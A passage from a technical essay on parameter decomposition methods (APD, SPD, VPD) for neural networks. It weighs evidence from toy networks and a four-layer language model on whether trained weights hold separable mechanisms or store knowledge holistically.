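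The method also assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, which means that mechanisms add up to the network's weights and that researchers can remove the inactive ones in any combination. Braun and colleagues checked this on a toy network by removing inactive components in random combinations, and they describe whether it holds for larger networks as an empirical question. A network that uses different mechanisms on different inputs would still violate parameter linearity if those mechanisms did not combine by simple addition, so VPD might fail even on a modular network.

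### Five forms of failure

A decomposition can fail in five measurable ways. The last column of the table lists an easy way to avoid each failure without learning anything about the network.

| Failure | Measure | Cheap way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor reconstruction | KL divergence between original and masked outputs | Give every subcomponent importance 1 |
| Large remainder | Average squared entry of Δ | Use singular value decomposition, which leaves no remainder |
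| High active count | Average number of subcomponents with importance above a threshold | Invent one component for each input |
| Fragility under adversarial ablation | KL divergence after an optimiser has looked for the worst masks | Give every subcomponent importance 1 |
| Different answers from different seeds | Similarity between the subcomponents found in separate runs | Use singular value decomposition, which gives the same parts every time |

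A bad decomposition can pass any one of these tests, so it matters whether one decomposition can pass several together. The failure relevant to the holistic thesis is that no run achieves accurate and robust outputs, a small remainder and a low active count at the same time.

The active count can be compared with a baseline from singular value decomposition, which splits a 768-by-768 matrix into at most 768 rank-one parts. The same limit applies to the larger matrices in the 2026 model, whose shorter side is also 768. All 24 matrices together therefore need at most 18,432 parts, even if every part is active on every input. A decomposition with an active count near that number has simplified nothing. The count also depends on the importance penalty, which the researchers set. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too high a penalty gives poor reconstruction and too low a penalty leaves too many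 subcomponents active, so a count is informative only together with its reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error depends on the masks. Researchers can use the importance values themselves as masks, which removes as much as those values allow. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training for low error under these masks could easily produce almost perfect results without capturing any more of how the model works. They treat the error under adversarial masks as the most important measure.

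That error has no natural threshold for failure, because it grows with the number of steps the optimiser takes. For scale, removing all the model's weight matrices gives a KL divergence of about 67, according to Bushnaq and colleagues. They do not want complete robustness, since a strong enough optimiser can exploit harmless interference. More steps could make almost any decomposition fail, so anyone testing one should fix the number of steps and the acceptable error before the run.

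A large remainder is often a partial failure. The subcomponents may capture some separable mechanisms while the remainder holds everything else. Even one genuine separable mechanism would refute the claim that the network has none. Most of what the network has learned could still be stored holistically, which is a weaker but perhaps more interesting claim.

A separate test is whether the method finds the same subcomponents when run with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random starting values. To compare two runs, researchers match each subcomponent in one with the most similar subcomponent in the other and average the similarities. They need to compare this average with one from untrained subcomponents, because even random directions will have some fairly close matches in a large enough set. Low agreement could mean that the method produces parts that aren't in the network, or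 that the network has several equally good decompositions, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider quite possible. Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether a network has one true decomposition or only a shortest description.

If every run passed the other four tests, disagreement between runs would not support the holistic thesis, because each decomposition would still count against it. Some disagreement is also harmless. A mechanism that uses a whole plane of directions at once can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so two runs could produce different pieces that add up to the same mechanism. It is therefore safer to compare whole components than subcomponents.

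### Four explanations for one failure

Suppose that researchers run VPD on a network and no decomposition passes the first four tests together. There are four possible explanations.

- The search was poor. A good decomposition exists, but the optimiser settled on a worse one. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, so there are many ways to get this wrong.
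- The compute ran out. The same search would have succeeded with more training steps, more subcomponents or a larger importance network.
- The criterion was wrong. The network has separable mechanisms, but not of the kind that the losses reward. For example, they may not add up in the way that parameter linearity requires.
- The network has no separable mechanisms, as the holistic thesis claims.

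The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which. One of his examples was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this result refuted the whole set of assumptions Newton's followers had used to derive the prediction, not the particle hypothesis by itself.

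The prediction that VPD will find a good decomposition also assumes that the network has separable mechanisms, that the criteria fit them, that the optimiser can find them, and that there is enough compute. A failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but the holistic thesis follows only if the network has no separable mechanisms.

A failure can still be evidence that a network has no separable mechanisms. Suppose the method always fails on a network without them, and someone initially gives the network a 50 per cent chance of having them. Let q be the probability that the method fails on a network that does have them. After a failure, the probability that the network has none is 1/(1 + q). If the method misses existing mechanisms nine times out of ten, this is about 53 per cent, barely above the initial 50. If it misses them one time in ten, the probability rises to about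 91 per cent. So q is one way to quantify the thoroughness that Ramsey and colleagues left unspecified.

Researchers can estimate q by running the method on control networks, whose mechanisms they already know. But the estimate will be too low if they use that knowledge to adjust the settings. Sharkey told Filan that he and his colleagues chose k for APD by trying different values until the method returned the mechanisms they knew were there. Researchers can't do this with a network nobody understands, so the method is more likely to miss mechanisms there.

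## What decompositions have found so far

Researchers first tested parameter decomposition on toy networks, which are small enough to work out what the mechanisms should be. This let them check whether the method found real parts before they applied it to a language model, whose mechanisms nobody knew.

### Toy networks

The simplest toy network takes five numbers, passes them through two hidden units and is trained to reproduce them at its output. Two hidden units can be enough because most inputs are zero on any given example. Each input has its own pair of weights leading to the hidden units, and a pair contributes nothing when its input is zero. The weight matrix should therefore split into five parts, one for each pair. Singular value decomposition could not find these parts, because it divides a 2-by-5 matrix into at most two. A larger version of the network has 40 inputs and 10 hidden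 units.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on both versions, and Bushnaq and colleagues later tested SPD on them. For each input, they compared the true weights with those in the closest-matching part, in both direction and size. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The size ratio is 1 if they are equally large.

| Toy network | APD: cosine similarity | APD: size ratio | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: size ratio |
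|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, with an extra matrix | mechanisms not found | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, with an extra matrix | mechanisms not found | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD recovered the parts almost exactly. In the smallest network, it used five of its 20 available subcomponents and shrank the rest to almost nothing. APD found the right directions but made the parts up to 11 per cent too small.

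The extra matrix in the last two rows sits between the hidden units and the output and passes the hidden activations on unchanged. Every input uses all of it, so a good method should not divide it into parts with separate functions. SPD represented it with two rank-one pieces in the smaller network and ten in the larger one, the fewest that can add up to the matrix. Nearly all of these pieces were needed on every input.

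These networks are a limited test of the holistic thesis, because each weight in the main matrix belongs to only one mechanism. A second toy network does involve superposed storage. It has to double each of 100 inputs if the input is positive and leave it alone if it is negative, and it has only 50 hidden units for the job. Each input enters along its own random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so practically every weight leading to the hidden units helps to process many inputs. SPD split these weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each input, and each used the hidden units in almost the same way as the original network did. (A hundred random directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles, so rotating the axes would undo most of the sharing. Ramsey might therefore say that this network was never truly distributed.)

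Braun and colleagues also tested APD's parts for this network by removing half of them at a time. The output barely changed when they kept the part for the current input, but the error rose sharply when they removed it. Some parts also helped compute the output for a second input, so APD had not fully separated the mechanisms. Both APD and SPD could identify the mechanisms when the hidden units were spread over two layers, but only SPD could when they were spread over three.

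The two methods gave different results for the weights that lead out of the hidden units. APD divided them into about 100 parts, one for each input, while SPD found a single block that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure beforehand which answer was right. They concluded that APD's answer was wrong because k, the number of components it had to use, was badly chosen, and that SPD's answer reproduced the original computation more cleanly.

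If they are right, APD reported separate mechanisms where there were none, so a decomposition can also give false evidence against holistic storage. This network is also a weaker control than it seems, because the researchers used the method they were testing to help settle part of the "known" answer. SPD could make the same mistake if they set the importance penalty too high, but then its importance values fell far below 1 and its reconstruction error rose, which made the mistake detectable.

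### A language model with four layers

Other researchers had applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, those researchers did not measure how well the result held up under adversarial ablation. The 2026 VPD decomposition covered all four layers of a model that Bushnaq and colleagues had trained on part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

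VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and left 9,972 of them alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. Runs that started with more subcomponents did not end with more live ones. At a typical token, 205 subcomponents had an importance above zero, about 2.1 per cent of the live ones.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | Average active per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
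| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, between eight and nine subcomponents are active in each weight matrix, and their total is about 1 per cent of the 18,432 parts in the singular value decomposition baseline.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the active parts can do what the full model does by measuring validation loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The original model's average loss is 2.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 per cent for the correct token. The decomposed versions scored between 2.72 and 3.02, with 3.02 corresponding to 4.9 per cent.

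Late in training, even improvements as small as these differences take a lot of computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues also reported "pretraining compute recovered". This is the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when its loss matched that of the decomposed version. If a decomposed version recovers 10 per cent, it predicts text only as well as the original did a tenth of the way through its training.

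| What stays in place (without the remainder) | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

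The fourth row most directly tests the claim that about 205 subcomponents are enough at each token. With only these subcomponents, the model predicts about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment that replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with a combination of learned features and recovered the equivalent of 10 per cent of GPT-4's training. They note that the figures are comparable only if both models were trained with similar efficiency.

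The table also shows that the supposedly unneeded subcomponents lower the loss. It is 2.72 when all of them are present, 2.84 when random masks leave about half of each in place, and 2.94 when all of them are removed. Together they account for a good deal of what the model learned in the last seven-eighths of its training.

The importance penalty determines how small a contribution has to be before VPD ignores it. With a lower penalty, more subcomponents would count as active and some of the lost accuracy would probably return. The loss figures therefore cannot establish what a defender of the holistic thesis could argue, that the decomposition has captured the coarse part of the model's knowledge while the finer part is spread over thousands of small contributions.

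### Attacks on the unneeded parts

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the decomposition with adversarial ablation, using one combination of masks for all 128 texts in a batch. They measured the KL divergence from the original model's output after different numbers of optimiser steps.

| Steps taken by the optimiser | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
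| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps the damage is moderate, and the model still writes text that makes some sense. After 320 steps the divergence is well over half of the 67 that Bushnaq and colleagues measured after deleting all the weight matrices.

A divergence of 67 is a misleading point of comparison, though, because a model can do much better without having learned anything about language. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would diverge from the original by at most about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. The models attacked for 160 and 320 steps do far worse than this because they confidently predict the wrong tokens.

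So removing some combinations of subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded ruins the model. Bushnaq and colleagues say their decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that a much more robust one is possible. Some of the damage may come from interference that the optimiser has added up, rather than from mistakes about which parts the model needs. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, although using one combination for all the texts should limit the damage from interference.

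### Do the parts have recognisable jobs?

Many of the subcomponents are active on inputs that people can easily describe. In the second layer, for example, one is active on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another on words for times, such as "December". Others are harder to describe. A language model that wrote short labels for the subcomponents labelled one as having no clear pattern and another as active on most tokens.

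To measure coherence more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. They gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. This is easier when the active texts have more in common. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

They compared the subcomponents with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a substitute for one of the model's MLP layers, which use a set of hidden units to process each token separately. It learns to imitate the layer's output by adding up a few features from a large set. Some transcoders have separate features for each layer, while others let one feature contribute to several layers.

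VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer's activations. They scored better than the features of transcoders trained, like VPD, to preserve the model's final output. These results count a subcomponent as active only if its importance is above 0.1, and the scores were much lower without that threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues defend the threshold on the ground that dropping the weaker activity raises the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

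The coherence of VPD's subcomponents is weak evidence against holistic storage. A transcoder's features can be just as coherent, even though they belong to a substitute network rather than to the original weights. The coherence may therefore come largely from regularities in the text, which any method that looks for rarely active parts would find.

Comparing prediction errors is more informative about the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, with either transcoders or VPD's active subcomponents, and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way. But some transcoders trained on the final output instead raised it less than VPD did, with one set raising it by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

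But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions in which they had been trained. Each substitute layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that earlier substitutes have distorted. Transcoders trained with the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received distorted ones. VPD raised it by about 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions, and also when Bushnaq and colleagues replaced only one layer at a time. They infer that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors, whereas VPD keeps pieces of the original computation.

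Removing a part tests its job more directly. Attention layers let a model draw on earlier tokens through several heads, which designers build in to work side by side. In the second layer, one subcomponent seemed to direct attention to the most recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed it, attention to those tokens fell sharply, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix made little difference. The subcomponent's weights were spread over several heads, so this job does not belong to any single head.

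The subcomponent has a distinct job, but it is barely a separable mechanism. It is needed on 96.7 per cent of tokens, so removing it would almost always change the output.

### Editing one part at a time

If a subcomponent does one job, a researcher should be able to change that job without disturbing the rest of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one matrix of the third layer that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They rewrote the output direction of one of them by hand so that it strongly favoured the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

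For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the same weight matrix, to produce the same change while leaving other predictions alone. They measured the unwanted changes on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general.

| Comparison with the edit by hand | Unwanted changes near emoticons | Unwanted changes in general text |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 10 examples | fewer | more |
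| Adapter trained on 947 examples | fewer | fewer |

The manual edit was the first technique they tried, and they expect better ones exist. They also call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

Even a perfect result would not have shown that the subcomponent was doing a separate job before the edit. The edit kept the subcomponent's input direction and replaced its output direction, so it shows that the input direction is a good detector of emoticons. But a researcher could attach a new output to a good detector in any network.

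A later experiment with the same decomposition comes closer to showing this, because it only rescaled parts that were already there. One of VPD's developers tried to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt adjusted the strengths of 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. It worked, but it often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian too, probably because most of the 16 were labeled as dealing with foreign languages in general. Only one label mentioned German alone.

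The second attempt trained only one number, the strength of that subcomponent. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce the model's German to the level of random guessing, while the English loss rose by less than 0.1. Low-rank adapters needed about 32 tokens to do the same. The single adjustment barely affected French and Spanish, even though it was not trained to preserve them, while the adapters damaged both. The single adjustment did harm Italian, which the subcomponent also responds to.

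The small number of tokens exaggerates the advantage, because the decomposition and the labels had already used plenty of German text. The more important result is that French and Spanish survived. The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign, which is a larger change than removing it, so if the subcomponent contributed much to French or Spanish, the reversal should have damaged them. This is good evidence that some of the weights' contribution to German is separate from their contribution to French and Spanish, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no part of the weights makes a separate contribution to any task. However, the experiment does not show how much German the model would lose if the subcomponent were only removed, and a part that serves a whole language is much broader than a single proposition.

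### Success and failure on the five measures

The 2026 decomposition clearly succeeds on two of the five measures. Its remainder is small, since validation loss rises by only 0.01 when the model runs on the subcomponents alone. Its active count is low, at about 1 per cent of the baseline. Neither singular value decomposition nor a lookup table would pass both tests and also tolerate random removals as well as this decomposition does.

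Reconstructing the model from its active subcomponents preserves most of its ability to predict text, but not the improvements that took most of its training. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the reconstruction is meant to show. It is accurate enough to show that a few subcomponents account for much of the model's computation at each token, but not accurate enough to show that they account for all of it.

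The decomposition fails under strong adversarial ablation. It might pass if the adversary were limited to 20 steps, but at 160 steps it would fail by any reasonable standard. Bushnaq and colleagues did not set a limit in advance, so the result can't be counted as a clear pass or a clear failure.

The decomposition also gives inconsistent results across seeds. When the researchers repeated it with different seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but well below the 1 of a perfect match. Runs can harmlessly differ in how they split a larger mechanism into rank-one pieces, but these differences seem to explain little of the gap, because agreement rose only to 0.32 when the researchers compared whole components. The network may have several equally good decompositions, or the runs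 may be stopping at different imperfect ones.

The 2026 decomposition therefore falls short of a full success. The toy network tests show that SPD can recover simple, known mechanisms in small networks, but they did not include adversarial ablation. The language model results already make the strongest form of the holistic thesis hard to defend for that model. It is still unclear how much of the model's knowledge is stored in separable parts, and whether the decomposition fell short because of the network or the method.

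## When the search fails or the compute runs out

A decomposition can fail even when the network has separable mechanisms. The optimiser may have settled on a worse decomposition than the best one available, or the run may have ended too early. Anyone can offer either explanation after any failure, so each needs a test that could show it is wrong.

### How a search misses what is there

All three versions of parameter decomposition search by gradient descent, which takes small steps that lower the loss. Progress stops at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss. A much better decomposition may exist elsewhere, but the optimiser would have to pass through worse ones to reach it.

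Braun and colleagues found that components often "died" during APD's search, meaning that no training input could activate them any longer. APD trained only the k highest-scoring components to reproduce the output, so a component that never scored highly had little chance of recovering. They started with 130 components to find 100 mechanisms in the toy network with 50 hidden units, and with 200 for the two-layer version.

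SPD gives an idle subcomponent more chances to recover. Random masks leave part of it in place, so training keeps adjusting it. The function that turns the importance network's output into a number from 0 to 1 would normally be flat at both ends. Training could not then raise a value stuck at 0, so Bushnaq and colleagues gave the flat stretches a slight slope.

They also found the search much easier when the exponent p in the importance loss was large, so VPD lowers p gradually. Before weighting, raising an importance value from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only 0.0003 to the penalty when p is at its starting value of 2, but about 0.05 when p reaches its final value of 0.4. A low exponent at the start could therefore shut down subcomponents before training has given them a function.

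APD was also very sensitive to its settings. For the toy network with five inputs, Braun and colleagues had to change how they scored the components, and the change did not help on other networks. They suspected interference, because the network squeezes five inputs into two dimensions, and they had less trouble with larger toy networks.

The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves, affects whether the optimiser reaches the best decomposition. The weight on the importance loss and APD's k affect which decomposition counts as best, so if either is wrong, even a perfect search will return the wrong answer. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD's importance weight and its two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversary, usually need the most tuning.

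APD tends to make parts too small, a problem known as shrinkage. This probably comes from its training objective rather than a failed search. Braun and colleagues suspect a trade-off between reproducing the output and minimising the penalty on rank, which APD calculated from the size of a component's weights. As a simplified example, suppose a component's true size is 1, and scaling it to size a gives an output error of (1 − a)² and a penalty of 0.2a. The total is 0.2 at the true size but 0.19 at size 0.9, so a perfect optimiser would make the component 10 per cent too small. SPD avoids this trade-off because its rank-one subcomponents need no rank penalty, and its importance loss depends on how often the network needs a subcomponent, not on its size.

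### Starting from the right answer

If researchers know the correct decomposition of a network, they can test whether the search or the objective (the weighted sum of the losses) is at fault. They set the components to the correct decomposition, measure the loss, then start the optimiser from that point and see whether it stays there.

| Loss at the known answer, compared with what the search reached | What the optimiser does from the known answer | Conclusion |
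|---|---|---|
| Lower | Stays | The search failed |
| Lower | Moves to a still lower loss | The search failed, and the objective is also wrong |
| About equal | Stays | The objective does not distinguish the two decompositions |
| Higher | Stays or moves to a lower loss | The objective is wrong |

In the shrinkage example, the optimiser would move from size 1 to 0.9 and the loss would fall from 0.2 to 0.19, which shows that the objective is wrong.

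To run this check with VPD, researchers would first have to train the importance network while holding the components fixed, because the network starts out random and the loss isn't meaningful until it is trained. They should use the final value of p throughout, because changing p changes the objective. They should also compare the losses term by term, because the known answer leaves no remainder, and the remainder loss has such a large weight that the known answer could have a much lower total even if it did worse on every other term.

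Nobody has a correct decomposition of a language model to start from, so the check needs a control network. The control should be about as hard to search as the network in question. SPD's success with five inputs and 20 subcomponents is weak evidence that a search over 38,912 subcomponents would succeed.

### Agreement between seeds

Researchers can repeat a decomposition with different random seeds even when they don't know the right answer. If one run ends with a lower loss than the others under the same objective, the others missed at least one better decomposition. Researchers can then use the best run as a partial substitute for a known answer, though an even better decomposition may still exist.

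If the runs reach the same loss but find different parts, several decompositions may be equally good. The average similarity of 0.28 between VPD runs also makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. Two subcomponents that score 0.5 on each score only 0.25 overall. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions separately, they found averages of 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs, versus about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents.

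High agreement between runs would show that the search is reliable, but not that it finds the right parts, because a flawed objective can lead every run to the same wrong answer. Transcoders trained separately on each layer had an average similarity of 0.81 across seeds, even though they are substitutes for the original layers. Agreement is therefore most useful for ruling out bad luck in the search, and the known-answer check is still needed to test the objective.

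### A known answer that was probably wrong

The known-answer check works only if the answer is right, and researchers can be mistaken even about a toy network. Researchers tried both APD and SPD on the network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units. For each input, the hidden units should output the input's value if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network seemed to compute all 100 functions by sharing its hidden units among them, which researchers call computation in superposition.

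The main evidence was that the trained network had a lower error than it would have had if 50 units each handled one input perfectly and the network ignored the other 50 inputs. Inputs range evenly from −1 to 1, so the average squared error in that case would be 1/6 on an ignored input and half that, about 0.083, over all 100 inputs.

Braun and colleagues already suspected that the network depended less on having few active inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called what it did "compressed computation" instead. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) then offered another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, first presented at a workshop in 2025. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also helped develop APD.

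In their explanation, a path carries the inputs around the hidden units to the output. The inputs travel along random directions that are not exactly at right angles, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. (In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03.) The correct outputs contain no leakage, so the hidden units can lower the error by cancelling the leakage, without computing more than 50 functions.

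Bhagat and colleagues showed that the network is equivalent to a simpler one with no bypass, whose target outputs include a small mixture of the other inputs. A mixing matrix sets the size of each contribution. When they set the matrix to zero, the trained network no longer beat the error of 0.083 on inputs with few active values. When they used random matrices, the advantage returned and grew with the size of the entries, up to about 0.03. If the network had been computing 100 functions, it should have kept its advantage without the mixing matrix.

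The mixing might still have helped training find a shared solution that would then work without mixing. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. Its error immediately returned to the level of a network that handles only half the inputs. This is similar to the known-answer check, because they started the optimiser at the supposed solution and found that it did not work. They could not completely explain the network trained with mixing. Weights they constructed from the mixing matrix alone also beat the simple strategy, but by less than the trained weights did.

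SPD's division of the input weights into 100 parts probably still holds despite this criticism, since the weights for a given input have almost no effect when that input is zero. But the result is much weaker evidence that SPD can separate computations that share hidden units. The criticism also weakens the case for preferring SPD's single block of output weights to APD's 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues preferred the single block partly because it seemed to fit a theory of computation in superposition, and that theory may not apply to this network.

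The check would also give a misleading result if the known answer were wrong. Suppose the single block is right, but a researcher trusts APD's 100 parts and starts SPD from them. If the optimiser moved to the single block and the loss fell, the researcher would wrongly conclude that SPD's objective was at fault.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) have since produced a better candidate for a control. They removed the bypass and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. For example, an error of 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest gives an average square of 0.5, while an error of 0.75 on every input gives 0.56. With fourth powers the averages are 0.5 and 0.32, so spreading the error evenly gives the lower loss.

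The network trained on squared error still learned half the inputs and ignored the rest, but the one trained on the fourth power of the error handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative without sharing. Each input used between five and seven hidden units, and each unit served between ten and twelve inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activation values produced by one input onto the units used by another, and the largest output was always the second input's. They plan to use this network to test APD and SPD.

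### Memory and the number of subcomponents

APD's full-size components would have needed far too much memory for the 2026 language model. Braun and colleagues say that, in the worst case, memory grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network ten times larger could need a hundred times as much.

A rank-one subcomponent takes much less memory because the method stores only its two directions. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 1,536. The table compares memory requirements for the four-layer model, using the matrix sizes and subcomponent counts that Bushnaq and colleagues report.

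| What has to be stored | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The weights that VPD splits | 28 million |
| 38,912 components as large as those weights | 1.1 trillion |
| 38,912 rank-one subcomponents | 121 million |
| The importance network | about 540 million |

With rank-one pieces, the importance network takes more memory than the decomposition itself.

When subcomponents take less compute, it is easier to test whether a decomposition failed because it had too few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents (about 19,000 to 156,000). Between 6,500 and 7,000 were still alive at the end of each run, counting a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once in a million tokens. The main run's figure of 9,972 used a different definition. The reconstruction error and the number of active subcomponents also stayed roughly constant.

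So a lack of subcomponents did not limit the 2026 decomposition. The result is also evidence against the worry that VPD simply produces as many parts as it has room for. Transcoders tend to do this, and their number of live features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

However, the runs may not have found the same 6,500 to 7,000 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest, which suggests that extra capacity did not split them into finer pieces. But subcomponents from different runs often have no close match, so few could have had two. The test also does not show whether longer training or a larger importance network would help. The main run lasted 400,000 steps and covered about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the language model was trained on.

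### Splitting only part of the network

Another way to reduce the compute needed is to decompose only the weights a network uses on chosen inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, call this targeted parameter decomposition. It uses two streams of data, the target inputs and a sample of all other inputs.

On the target inputs, a few subcomponents have to reproduce the output however much of the remainder an adversary removes. On other inputs, the remainder always stays in place, so it can hold every mechanism that the target does not need. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of input, which discourages the subcomponents from interfering with the non-target ones.

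The second stream is necessary because a narrow set of inputs tests the weights in only a few directions. If the method used only the target inputs, nothing would constrain its subcomponents in the other directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this simpler approach on two prompts. The subcomponents reproduced the right outputs, but removing them badly disrupted the model on other text.

In the toy network with 100 inputs, targeting three of them recovered the three matching parts of the input weights. Five subcomponents were enough, while a full decomposition needs at least 100. The search took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

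They then returned to the four-layer language model and targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This run used about 7 per cent of the full decomposition's computation and found 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS, the divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45, with about 90 subcomponents active at each token. Vigouroux and Sharkey say this matches or improves on the full decomposition's accuracy. With only these subcomponents in place, the model still handled CSS fairly well but failed on other programming languages and English.

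If a full decomposition fails and a targeted one succeeds on the same weights, the network must have at least some separable mechanisms, and the full search was probably too hard or too short. The CSS result points in this direction, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because CSS is much more repetitive than general text and may be easier to reconstruct with few parts.

Agreement between seeds also improved on a narrower problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds found very similar input directions, and most of the output directions agreed well. Some of the disagreement between full decompositions may therefore come from an incomplete search.

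But if two mechanisms always operate together on a narrow target, the method may combine them into one subcomponent. The targeted run found 77 subcomponents for the two prompts, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same inputs. The network may therefore use more than 77 mechanisms on these prompts, and agreement about the combined parts doesn't guarantee agreement about finer ones.

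Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token-conversion matrices. They found subcomponents that mattered for only one of two completions, "np" after "numpy" or "pd" after "pandas". Removing these subcomponents erased the corresponding completion while changing the output on other text by a divergence of less than 0.01. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They had not trained the decomposition to allow such swaps, so this result is good evidence that the subcomponents have distinct roles in the original network.

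This comes closer to removing a single stored item than the earlier German experiment did. A programmer's abbreviation is hardly a belief about the world, and Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised sequences are relatively easy to erase. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no item contributes separately to the weights of a trained language model.

### When to stop blaming compute

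One can always blame a failed decomposition on too little compute. If that explanation is right, larger budgets should keep improving the result. After 500 steps, the full decomposition of the 100-input toy network was still poor, but its loss was falling. Running it longer was the right choice, because the search converged at about 2,500 steps.

To test the prediction for VPD, researchers need to complete several runs with different budgets and compare the final errors at the same active count. The loss curve from a single run is not enough, because the exponent p changes during training.

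Suppose they did this for two networks and considered an error of 0.05 acceptable.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Error for the first network | Error for the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

For the first network, the error halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continued, the error would reach 0.05 with 10,000 times the original compute, so a lack of compute could reasonably explain the failure so far. For the second network, the error falls by 0.30 and then by only 0.06. If each improvement continued to be a fifth of the one before, the error would level off at about 0.425, and no amount of compute would bring it down to 0.05.

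Three runs are too few to establish either trend, and a plateau can have other causes. The best learning rate may change with the size of the run, so researchers should retune the settings each time. A search stuck in a local minimum also produces a plateau, and trying new seeds may help more than running it longer.

Too little compute stops being a reasonable explanation for the failure once the error has levelled off despite a large increase in compute, retuning and new seeds, and the same amount of compute is enough to decompose a control network of similar size and difficulty. The explanation is even weaker if targeted decompositions fail on narrow sets of inputs, where the search should be much easier. Anyone who still blames compute should say how much more the method needs and what error it should then reach, so that others can check.

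## When mechanisms exist but the method's criteria miss them

Even a perfect search would only find the decomposition with the lowest total loss, so the method can miss a network's real mechanisms if another way of splitting the weights has an equal or lower loss.

### Circuits that are always on

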